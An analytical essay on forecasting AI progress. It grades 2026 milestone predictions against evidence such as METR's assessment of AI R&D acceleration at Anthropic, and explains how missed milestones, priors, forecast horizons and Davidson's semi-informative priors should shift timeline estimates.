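The speed-up milestones were hard to grade even before 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that heavy users among its staff estimated the benefit of its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, at a median of two times and a mean above three. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in a LessWrong post by wunan, said that these figures, taken at face value, put progress ahead of even the most aggressive scenarios, including Greenblatt's fast path, but he suspected they were inflated. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic risk report and found that the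 company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

The dispute grew in April 2026, when Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from a model called Claude Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt put the true speed-up at about 1.55 across all staff and 1.75 for research engineering, with low confidence. He thought a real fourfold gain very unlikely. If he came to believe in one, his median for AI R&D parity would move from five years away to about two and a half. (Parity is the point at which a company would do better to lose all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020.)

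Even his own lower estimate showed faster progress than he had forecast in November. He had expected engineers to be 1.75 times as fast at the end of the year, and he estimated that they were already that fast in April. On the fast path, they would have been 1.8 times as fast in March, so on this measure the first milestone of 2026 was nearly met.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), also from April, Greenblatt did raise his probability of full AI R&D automation by the end of 2028, from around 15% to about 26%. That is a Bayes factor of 2, although he warned that his guesses were unstable. Several new models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, as long as the AI could easily test its own work and didn't need many new ideas.

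In November, Greenblatt had predicted that AI's time horizon on such easily checked projects would be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to him to be about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, however, the time horizon was still only a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. AI also showed poor judgement about what to try and whether results were good, and Greenblatt thought this was improving more slowly than other skills. His median forecast for AI R&D parity was still early 2031.

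METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provides the best evidence on the later milestones. METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is close to the doubled pace in METR's overall estimate.

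A doubling of overall progress isn't a doubling of engineers' speed. Redwood Research gives a rough conversion. Only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms, and finding those takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If AI makes staff L times as fast and computing power stays the same,

$$\text{pace of AI progress} = \tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in METR's estimate, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.8 times the old one. That requires L to be about 4.2, a little below the September milestone of five and far above the 1.75 Greenblatt had expected for December. The milestone refers to engineers rather than all staff, and AI probably helps engineers more, so the value for engineers may be even closer to five.

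That figure is very uncertain, however. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. With the same 80% share, the low end would mean staff working 1.75 times as fast, which is about what Greenblatt had forecast, and the high end would mean 9 times as fast, which is well beyond the fast path. Greenblatt also considered exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and over that range the central figure of 4.2 becomes anything from 3 to 14.

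Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reached a higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She began with a similar model, in which doubling the pace requires staff to work four to nine times as fast. She then allowed for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, which raised her estimate to about ten times, though she called it very uncertain. She noted that this was close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff figures very weak evidence because people had answered informal polls with little effort, so the agreement adds little support to her estimate.

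The milestones also required AI to work on its own, and here the year fell further behind the fast path.

| Date | Fast path | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast | About 1.75 in April, by Greenblatt's estimate |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times; AI usually completes two-week tasks | No reliable measurement |
| September 2026 | 5 times; AI usually completes tasks of many months | About 4 for all staff in October, inferred from METR's estimate; AI mainly assisting people |
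| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Not yet in early November |

METR found that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of its conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he noted METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. On the fast path, AI would be doing the job of a junior research engineer by September, with only a bit of management.

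The year therefore went roughly as in Greenblatt's in-between case, though the speed of research was probably closer to the fast path than to his own forecast. His timelines moved in the direction he had predicted. Anthropic's view is harder to track because it gave no probability in 2025. It stated flatly that powerful AI would be built during the current US administration, which ends in January 2029, and Greenblatt read that as perhaps 80%. In May 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of fully autonomous AI R&D by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). If Clark meant a figure near 60%, he was less confident about an easier milestone than the company had seemed about powerful AI, which suggests a move towards later dates. But he may never have shared the company's earlier confidence.

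Nobody outside Anthropic can check much of this. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. People also disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In the same week, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra judged from METR's findings that it had already met it.

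When it is unclear whether AI reached a milestone, it is sensible to average the two posteriors rather than pick the more convenient one. For Greenblatt's June milestone, under the 10% assumption, a hit would put his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at 15% and a miss would put it at 5%. Someone who thinks a hit and a miss equally likely should end up at 10%.

### Choosing informative milestones

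Greenblatt wanted milestones that Anthropic expected and he didn't, and that would change his mind substantially if they came true. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to find such milestones. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), it interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. It first asked them whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then which nearer events would most change their answer.

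A conditional tree records the results. Each nearer event is a branching point with its own probability, and each branch has a new probability for the distant question. The person can then say which later event would matter most on each branch. This method would have filled the gap in Greenblatt's analysis, because it requires estimates of both the milestone's probability and the belief that would follow a hit or a miss. It also exposes inconsistent answers, since the probabilities on the two branches, weighted by the chance of each branch, must average to the person's present belief.

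The institute ranks questions by their value of information, meaning how much the answer should change the forecast on average. Let U be the distant event and M the milestone. If D measures the size of the change in belief, the value of information is

$$\text{VOI} = P(M)\,D(M) + P(\text{not } M)\,D(\text{not } M)$$

A standard measure of the change after a result x is

$$D(x) = P(U \mid x)\log_2\frac{P(U \mid x)}{P(U)} + P(\text{not } U \mid x)\log_2\frac{P(\text{not } U \mid x)}{P(\text{not } U)}$$

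The result is in bits. For someone who starts at 50%, as in the examples below, a question that settled the matter completely would provide one bit of information.

| Chance of the milestone if U is true | If U is false | After a hit | After a miss | VOI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% | 0.15 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 49% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% | 0.01 |

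The third milestone would be almost conclusive if AI reached it, but AI is so unlikely to reach it that waiting for it is nearly pointless. AI will probably reach the last milestone whichever view is right. The same is true of many popular benchmark targets, so we learn little about superintelligence when AI hits one.

The interviews produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then gave the probabilities needed to score them. On average, the questions due to resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The comparison was not demanding, because nobody had chosen the platform questions for their bearing on extinction. The scores also depend on the eight forecasters' judgements of how they would change their minds, and they may not do so in that way when the answers arrive.

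Greenblatt's December milestone scores higher on this measure than his June one. Suppose the June milestone had a 10% chance, and that hitting it would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to 15%, while missing it would have lowered it to 5%. It would then have provided about 3% of the most he could learn. He wrote that even if engineering were fully automated by December, powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not. If we assume his probability in that case would be 45%, and again give the milestone a 10% chance, a miss would lower his 6% to under 2%, and the milestone would score about 36% of the maximum. But a December result would leave only about three months to act on it before powerful AI would arrive on the fast path, whereas a June result would have left nine.

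## How the forecast horizon changes the weight of a miss

A single missed milestone can nearly rule out superintelligence within two years but hardly change the chance of it within twenty. This is partly because a delay of several months uses up most of the slack in a short forecast and little of the slack in a long one. But a miss can also be a sign that progress is slower in general, in which case the expected delay is longer for more distant forecast dates.

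### Later medians and lower probabilities

Forecasters describe a change of mind either by how far their median date has moved or by how much the probability of arrival by some fixed date has fallen. The same update can look large on one measure and small on the other.

Take a near forecaster, who expects superintelligence in two years, and a far forecaster, who expects it in twenty. Both have normal (bell-shaped) distributions of arrival dates. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is one year for the near forecaster and ten for the far one. If a missed milestone convinces both of them to add a delay of d years, both medians move by d. The chance of arrival by the old median date falls from 50% to

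$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations from its mean. A one-year delay cuts the near forecaster's 50% to 16%, but the far forecaster's only to 46%. A two-year delay cuts them to 2% and 42%.

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts in 2025 show the same pattern. He had thought it plausible that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate by the summer. It didn't, and in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. For the start of 2033, he lowered it only from 50% to 45%. These changes roughly halved his odds for 2029 but reduced his odds for 2033 by less than a fifth.

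Normal curves fitted to each pair of numbers put his median at the start of 2033 before the update and the middle of 2033 after it, a shift of only half a year. Moving his whole original curve half a year later would have reduced the 2029 figure only to about 22%. He lowered it to 15% because the miss counted mainly against one route to an early date. He had thought that much larger training runs, and much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), might produce a sudden jump in 2025. Without that jump, most ways to finish before 2028 seemed to him to need a large breakthrough.

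A miss can also make a forecaster less certain, which partly offsets the fall in the probability of early arrival. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project expected its uncertainty to shrink on average as data came in, but said it could grow if arrival began to look later. The remaining probability would then spread over more years, when computing power and research staff will probably grow more slowly. For example, a miss might lead a forecaster to move the median from three years away to four. If the standard deviation stays at 1.5 years, the chance of arrival within three years falls from 50% to 25%. If it rises to 2.5 years, the chance falls only to 34%.

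### One slow year or a slower pace

So far the delay has been the same for both forecasters, but it often isn't. Imagine that AI makes 65% of the predicted progress in the first year of a forecast. If something temporary caused the shortfall, such as a failed training run, progress then returns to the predicted speed and every later milestone is 0.35 years late. This is a one-off delay. If the forecaster simply overestimated how fast AI improves, the slower pace persists, and the whole forecast takes 1/0.65 times as long. For an event originally T years away, the new total is

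$$T + 0.35 \quad \text{(one-off)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{T}{0.65} \quad \text{(persistent)}$$

A one-off shortfall delays a 2.5-year forecast and a 10-year forecast by about four months each, to 2.85 and 10.35 years. A persistent shortfall delays the 2.5-year forecast by 16 months, to about 3.85 years, and the 10-year forecast by more than five years, to about 15.4 years.

A one-off shortfall barely affects a distant forecast, but a persistent slowdown in growth can affect it as much as a near one. Uncertainty usually grows with the forecast horizon, so this example sets the standard deviation at 40% of the horizon, which is one year for a 2.5-year forecast and four years for a 10-year forecast. A one-off shortfall cuts the chance of arrival by the original date from 50% to 36% for the short forecast and to 47% for the long one. A persistent slowdown cuts it to 9% for both.

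A one-off delay also can't be longer than the period in which it happened, so even nine months without any AI progress would by itself set back later dates by only nine months. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, reports that his median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026. That is more than two years in nine months, so he must have changed his view of the future pace as well as recording a delay. The group had replaced its old model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

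### Averaging the two

A forecaster rarely knows whether a shortfall will persist. One way to handle this is to treat the first year's pace as a noisy measurement of the long-run pace. Let s be the standard deviation of the forecaster's original belief about the long-run pace, centred on 1, and n the standard deviation of the noise in a single year. If both are normal, the new estimate is

$$\text{long-run pace} = 1 - w(1 - 0.65), \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

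The weight w is 0 if a single year's progress gives no information about the future pace and 1 if it completely determines the new estimate. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the long-run pace equals the noise in a single year's progress, w is one half and the new estimate is 0.825. One year has passed and 0.65 years of predicted progress have happened, so the total becomes 1 + (T − 0.65)/0.825.

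| Original forecast | One-off (w = 0) | Equal weight (w = 0.5) | Persistent (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 2.85 | 3.24 | 3.85 |
| 10 years | 10.35 | 12.3 | 15.4 |

Averaging the dates instead of the paces gives slightly later results, 3.35 and 12.9 years, because time is inversely related to pace. This calculation is better for someone who thinks the slowdown will either vanish completely or persist in full.

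A single year's results deserve less weight when progress is noisy, as it is in AI. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. But 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that when METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speedup, to 2.9.

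The actual pace also varies from year to year. By Redwood Research's figures, METR's time horizon doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, compared with a long-run average of around 210. Greenblatt noted that the 2025 figure might reflect a single jump when OpenAI released its o3 model, followed by ordinary progress. He expected a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years. In doublings per year, that is equivalent to a weighted average of about 40% the 2025 pace and 60% the long-run pace.

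Greenblatt turned out to be too cautious. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend. Averaging was still reasonable with the data Greenblatt had, and it would have made his error smaller if progress had slowed.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in other technologies. *How predictable is technological progress?* models the falling cost of a technology as a random walk with drift: each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) divides the error of a forecast into accumulated shocks and error in the estimated long-run rate. If the yearly shocks have standard deviation K and the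 forecaster estimated the rate from m years of data, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from the shocks, which act like one-off delays, and the second from error in the rate, which acts like a persistent delay. With five years of data, error in the rate makes up 29% of the total for a forecast two years ahead, 67% at ten years and 80% at twenty. For a distant date, then, a miss is useful mainly as evidence about the long-run rate.

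In this model, one more year changes the estimated rate only modestly. After five earlier years, a sixth at 65% of the expected pace lowers the estimate to about 94% of that pace, and a 10-year forecast becomes 10.9 years. But the model assumes the underlying rate never changes. People who extrapolate AI progress expect the rate to change when investment slows or AI takes over research, which is a good reason to give recent years more weight than earlier ones.

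### Steps that have to come first

Some milestones must be reached before the end point can be. If AI hasn't reached one of them, the chance of reaching the end point by a given date can't exceed the chance of completing every remaining necessary step by then. This is the clearest way one miss can almost rule out a near date.

As an illustration, suppose AI must complete three steps in order, each taking a random, exponentially distributed time that averages one year. AI should have completed the first step by now. The table gives the chance of finishing all three in the time left.

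| Time left | First step done | First step missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26% | 8% |
| 2 years | 59% | 32% |
| 5 years | 96% | 88% |
| 20 years | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The steps in this example are independent. A miss counts for more if one slow step suggests that the others will be slow too. Eli Lifland explained on AXRP that he expects the speeds of successive stages to be correlated. Greenblatt sees a possible exception if automating research engineering turns out to be surprisingly easy. He would then expect a longer wait from that point until all AI research is automated, because the remaining work would be harder by comparison.

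Greenblatt used a chain of this kind for his 2029 forecast. He thought AI would first have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time, then automate research engineering, then automate AI research as a whole. In August 2025 he gave AI a 25% chance of reaching the first stage by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks it can complete to double every 96 days. He thought the second stage would probably take more than a year and the third roughly three to eighteen months, though both would be shorter if progress had been fast enough to reach the first by 2028.

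Even then, he thought it unlikely that AI would finish both stages by the start of 2029. If "unlikely" means less than 50%, this route gives a probability below 12.5%. His total was about 15%, so a few percentage points must come from other routes, such as AI becoming able to do month-long tasks during 2028 and the remaining steps following within months. An upper limit like this depends on the assumed minimum time between steps.

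Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 shows how much that minimum matters. In early November 2026, AI was not yet doing virtually all research engineering. In the fast timeline that Greenblatt built for Redwood Research, powerful AI followed this milestone by about three and a half months. Under his generous deadline of the start of July 2027, the prediction could therefore still come true if AI reached the milestone by mid-March. But he also thought it reasonably likely that the gap would be more than a year. In that case, AI needed to have reached the milestone by July 2026, and the prediction had already failed. A forecast of powerful AI by 2035 leaves plenty of time for either gap.

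The argument applies only to milestones that are necessary for superintelligence. A company doesn't need to be worth $500 billion before it builds superintelligence, so a late valuation is evidence about the pace of progress but doesn't limit how soon superintelligence could arrive. A time horizon on METR's tasks is a less clear case. Greenblatt expects the measure to lose much of its meaning beyond month-long tasks, and AI might automate research without reaching a particular score on it.

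### Doubling times and acceleration

Small differences in growth rate add up over a long forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic start from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. Eleven doublings would raise that to about three working months. AI would reach that horizon after 44 months, in November 2028, if each doubling took four months, and after 77 months, in August 2031, if each took seven.

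After the first year, four-month doublings would have taken the time horizon to two hours, and seven-month doublings to about 49 minutes. Someone who predicted two hours and observed 49 minutes would have seen doublings occur at 57% of the predicted rate. If that rate persists, three-month tasks would be reached almost three years later than forecast. One-hour tasks, which take only two doublings from the starting point, would be reached six months later than forecast.

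These figures are based on a constant doubling time. To allow for AI speeding up research, the next table starts from a doubling time of four months and shortens each later doubling by a fixed percentage.

| Each doubling shorter by | Eleven doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44 months | 80 months |
| 5% | 34 months | 51 months |
| 10% | 27 months | 35 months |
| 15% | 22 months | 26 months |

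The last nine doublings add three years without acceleration, but only eight months with 10% acceleration. Acceleration therefore shortens the time between very different capabilities, so a forecast of something far beyond today's AI can have a date only three years away. Such a forecast is as vulnerable to a short delay as any other near-term forecast. If a miss suggests that the acceleration won't happen at all, the forecast time for twenty doublings goes from 35 months back to 80.

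Early data are weak evidence about which row of the table is right. After twelve months, AI would have gone through 3 doublings with no acceleration and about 3.4 with 10%. The two time horizons would differ by a factor of only 1.3, which measurement error could easily hide. A direct measurement of how much AI speeds up research would be more informative than another point on the time horizon curve, if anyone could do it well.

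Such a measurement changed forecasts sharply in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an effect that large by then had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now considered a Superhuman AI Researcher (AI good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it) likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Applying a persistent delay to forecasts because of the group's low February grade for research speed-up would have made them badly wrong.

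The blogger thezvi doubted the new date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. He warned that past observations are noisy, and that small changes in how fast things accelerate can greatly change when they happen. That caution applies to evidence for short timelines as much as to missed predictions.

### Turning a 65% pace into dates

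In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027. The AI Futures Project graded actual progress at 65% of the scenario's pace. In February 2026 it calculated that if progress continued at that rate, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Counting from the scenario's publication in April 2025 gives the same result. In the scenario, takeoff begins 1.75 years after publication and ends 2.75 years after it. Dividing by 0.65 turns these into about 2.7 and 4.2 years. The start comes roughly a year later and the end roughly a year and a half later, because a persistent slowdown delays later events more.

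The conversion assumes the whole shortfall persists. If progress had returned to the scenario's speed at the start of 2026, nine months at 65% of that speed would have delayed takeoff by only about three months, to between spring 2027 and spring 2028. Giving the two possibilities equal weight implies a future pace of 0.825 times the scenario's and takeoff between mid-2027 and autumn 2028.

The choice of pace matters even more. The same division, without any other adjustment, gives these dates:

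| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 65% | late 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 58% | spring 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 17% | mid-2035 | mid-2041 |

The group's estimates in August 2026 went as high as 90%, and 58% was the low end of its preferred averages in February. The last row uses its February grade for AI's effect on research speed. A critic on the site Second Thoughts argued that this grade deserved more attention, because the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. The AI 2027 team replied that AI companies' revenue, a sign of real usefulness, had since risen above the scenario's projection. The 17% grade is also a poor measure of speed, because the starting estimate was revised. Still, anyone who thinks the effect on research is the only measure that matters for takeoff can't simply use the 65%.

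Dividing by 0.65 also assumes that companies keep adding computing power and staff as quickly as before. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes instead that the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of computing power, and applies this to OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030. Slower growth delays long tasks and high success rates the most, because AI reaches easier milestones while computing power is still growing quickly.Forecasts can therefore be accurate for the first few years and still be far too early for later milestones. If growth continued at full speed for three years and then halved, a milestone three years away would arrive on time, but one that needs five years of full-speed progress would take seven, and one that needs ten would take 17.

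The AI Futures Project first set its newer model to reproduce the 65% dates with no slowdown in the growth of training compute and human labour. Adding the slowdown delayed the start of takeoff by roughly half a year, to mid-2028, and superintelligence by roughly a year, to mid-2030.

The adjusted takeoff lasts two years, which matches Lifland's median at the time. Kokotajlo's median was only about one year, even though he expected takeoff to begin later, in 2029. The model also leaves out AI's effect on hardware research, which the group says would shorten takeoff. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's view of acceleration should use the 65% pace mainly for the period before coding is fully automated, and estimate the length of takeoff separately.

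## How the prior changes the weight of a miss

Suppose three forecasters see AI miss the same milestone. They agree, as in the earlier example, that a miss had a 30% chance if progress is fast, 70% if it is steady and 95% if current methods are going to stall. They disagree only about how probable each of these scenarios was beforehand.

| Forecaster | Fast | Steady | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 80% → 61% | 15% → 27% | 5% → 12% |
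| Moderate | 30% → 14% | 50% → 56% | 20% → 30% |
| Sceptic | 5% → 2% | 45% → 39% | 50% → 59% |

The enthusiast and the sceptic changed their odds on fast progress by almost the same factor after the miss, although the enthusiast's probability fell by 19 percentage points and the sceptic's by only 3. The enthusiast's odds on fast progress against everything else fell from 4 to about 1.6, which multiplied them by 0.39. The sceptic's fell from 0.053 to 0.019, which multiplied them by 0.36.

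After a miss, the probability of steady progress rises for the enthusiast and falls for the sceptic. A miss raises the probability of a hypothesis if the miss was more likely under that hypothesis than the forecaster expected overall. A miss had a 70% chance under steady progress, while the enthusiast had put the overall chance at 39% and the sceptic at about 80%. The same result can therefore move two careful people in opposite directions, much as Ryan Greenblatt expected an in-between year to move him and Anthropic.

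### Priors or likelihoods

People who draw different conclusions from a miss may also disagree about the likelihoods, or how probable the miss was under each hypothesis. A fourth forecaster might share the moderate's prior but think the milestone was hard to reach even on the fast path, and so give a miss a 60% chance on that path instead of 30%. After the miss, she would put the probability of fast progress at 25%, compared with the moderate's 14%.

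Dividing each person's odds after the miss by their odds before it shows which kind of disagreement it is. The ratio is between 0.36 and 0.39 for the enthusiast, the moderate and the sceptic, so these three differ only in their priors. It is 0.78 for the fourth forecaster, who treats the miss as weaker evidence than the others do.

More evidence usually brings people with different priors closer together, but it can drive people with different likelihoods further apart, because each miss shifts one person's confidence more than the other's. Likelihoods are easier to argue about, though, because each is an estimate of something narrow, such as how often AI would score below 65% on a given test if superintelligence were three years away. People can also write down their estimates before the result comes in. Someone who decides only after a miss that the milestone was never very important has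 changed a likelihood to protect a conclusion.

A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. For example, a forecaster might give 85% to fast progress, 15% to steady progress and 0% to a stall. After ten independent misses in a row, this forecaster would be almost certain of steady progress and would still give a stall no chance, although ten misses are 21 times as likely under a stall as under steady progress. If the forecaster had initially moved one percentage point from fast progress to a stall, the same misses would have raised the probability of a stall to about 59%. Few people choose a zero deliberately. Usually they have left a hypothesis out, such as by building a model in which every simulated future eventually reaches superintelligence.

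### Another year without arrival

The simplest miss of all is another year without superintelligence. How much it should change a forecast depends on how the forecaster had spread probability over the years. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the same problem with a search for a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in one of a desk's eight drawers, all equally likely, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. After n empty drawers,

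$$P(\text{next drawer}) = \frac{0.1}{1-0.1n}, \qquad P(\text{any remaining drawer}) = \frac{0.1\,(8-n)}{1-0.1n}$$

| Empty drawers so far | Chance for the next drawer | Chance of finding the letter at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 6 | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Suppose a letter may be in one of a desk's drawers or not in the desk at all. Each empty drawer rules out one possibility and makes all the others proportionally more likely, including the possibility that the letter isn't in the desk. The chance of finding the letter in the next drawer therefore rises, even as the chance of finding it at all falls. The LessWrong post *Hope Function* notes how much difficulty the researchers' subjects had in finding the correct answer.

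The same reasoning applies to years instead of drawers. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving in each of the next eight years, and a 20% chance of coming later or never. After four years without it, they should raise the chance for the fifth year from 10% to about 17%, and lower the chance that it comes within the eight years from 80% to about 67%. Both changes follow from the original prior, so it would be a mistake to call the first stubborn or the second a retreat.

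The drawer search also helps explain why people keep looking. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model research as a choice among several projects, of which at most one can succeed. They show that if the search is worth starting, the best policy is never to stop before finding the innovation, even though the search may never succeed. Under these assumptions, companies would rationally keep investing after many failures even if their goal were out of reach. Continued spending on AI after missed milestones is therefore weak evidence that success is close.

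### How fast the median should slip

The drawer search has a hard limit because there are only eight drawers. Waiting affects other priors differently. The next table compares three priors that start with a median of ten years. With a constant hazard, the chance of arrival in the coming year is the same no matter how long the wait has been. With a hard deadline, arrival is equally likely in each of the next 20 years and certain by the end. With a heavy tail, a large share of the probability lies far in the future.

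| Prior | Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after ten years of waiting | Median after ten years of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6.7% | 6.7% | year 20 |
| Hard deadline | 5% | 10% | year 15 |
| Heavy tail | 9.1% | 4.8% | year 30 |

For every year that passes without the event, the median date moves back by one year under the constant hazard, by half a year under the deadline and by two years under this heavy tail. A forecaster who believes in a constant hazard is therefore right to keep the median ten years away, even though people joke about such forecasts.

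A heavy-tailed prior is natural for someone who doesn't know how hard the task is. If the task is easy, success probably comes early, so each year of failure is evidence that it is hard. Someone who knew the difficulty exactly would learn nothing from a failure, so their hazard would stay constant.

Most scaling-based forecasts give little probability to the first year, so a first year without superintelligence is nearly uninformative. For example, a bell-shaped forecast with a median of five years and a standard deviation of two gives about a 2% chance of arrival in the first year. If that year passes without superintelligence, the median arrival date should move later by about three weeks. The passage of time therefore explains hardly any of the shift of more than two years in Daniel Kokotajlo's median.

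### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) worked out how the failure so far to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should change a forecast of when it will be built. He defined AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year the field began, and heard only how much time, research and computing power had gone into AI and that nobody had yet succeeded.

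He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the fraction of successes. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI was 1 in 66 for 2021 and about 20% by the end of 2036.

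Davidson thinks this result is far too high. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The answer also depends on what length of time counts as one attempt, which is an arbitrary choice. Treating each month as an attempt, instead of each year, raises the ten-year figure from 91% to 99%.

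His replacement has two adjustable numbers. The first-trial probability f is the chance of success on the first attempt. The number of virtual successes v sets how firmly the forecaster holds that starting view. The forecaster behaves as if v successes had already occurred in v/f attempts, which is a success rate of f. After n real failures the rate becomes

$$P(\text{success next}) = \frac{v}{v/f + n} = \frac{1}{1/f + n/v}$$

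Laplace's rule is the special case with f = 1/2 and v = 1.

Suppose f is 1/100 and 100 years have passed without success. With one virtual success (v = 1), the chance for the next year falls to 1 in 200. With ten, it falls only to 1 in 110, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) also calculates. Davidson finds the second change too small. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, a century of failure would have only about a 37% probability, which is low enough to justify a larger update. He prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1.

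As v grows, the formula approaches a constant hazard, because the forecaster is so sure of the difficulty that failures barely change the estimate. Small values of v produce heavy tails. The formula can't represent a hard deadline, and Davidson recommends a uniform distribution only to people with a real reason to believe in a deadline. He also rejects the bell curve over very long periods, because in its tail each failure raises confidence in success the next year, and he thinks 500 years of failure shouldn't make anyone increasingly sure of success in the 501st.

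His central estimate for f is 1/300. With v = 1 and 64 failures, the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1 in 364, and the chance by the end of 2036 was 4.2%. The 2036 figure ranges only from 3.6% to 5.1% as v goes from 0.5 to 10, but from 1.5% to 8.9% as f goes from 1/1000 to 1/100. The starting view, set by f, therefore affects the forecast far more than v, which controls how that view is revised. Six more years without AGI, through the end of 2026, would have lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

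The choice of v matters much more for someone who expects success soon. Suppose a forecaster gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in the first year, and three years passed without it. Their probability for the next year should be 12.5% with one virtual success, but almost 19% with ten.

### What counts as a trial

An attempt, or trial, can be defined by research effort instead of calendar time. AI research has grown unusually fast, so a year of it may deserve more weight than a year in a typical field. Davidson's central assumption was that the total years researchers had spent on AI grew by 11% annually. He compared this with 4.3%, the average growth in the number of researchers across American research and development. He treated each 1% increase in total effort as a trial and chose f so that a field growing at 4.3% would get the same forecast as it did with calendar-year trials.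 On those figures, one year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in a typical field.

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run so far. Davidson judged that one doubling of total research effort was worth about five doublings of compute. He took this from an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, where better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. An ordinary field takes about 16 years to double its total effort, so each doubling of compute counts as a little over three years of ordinary research.

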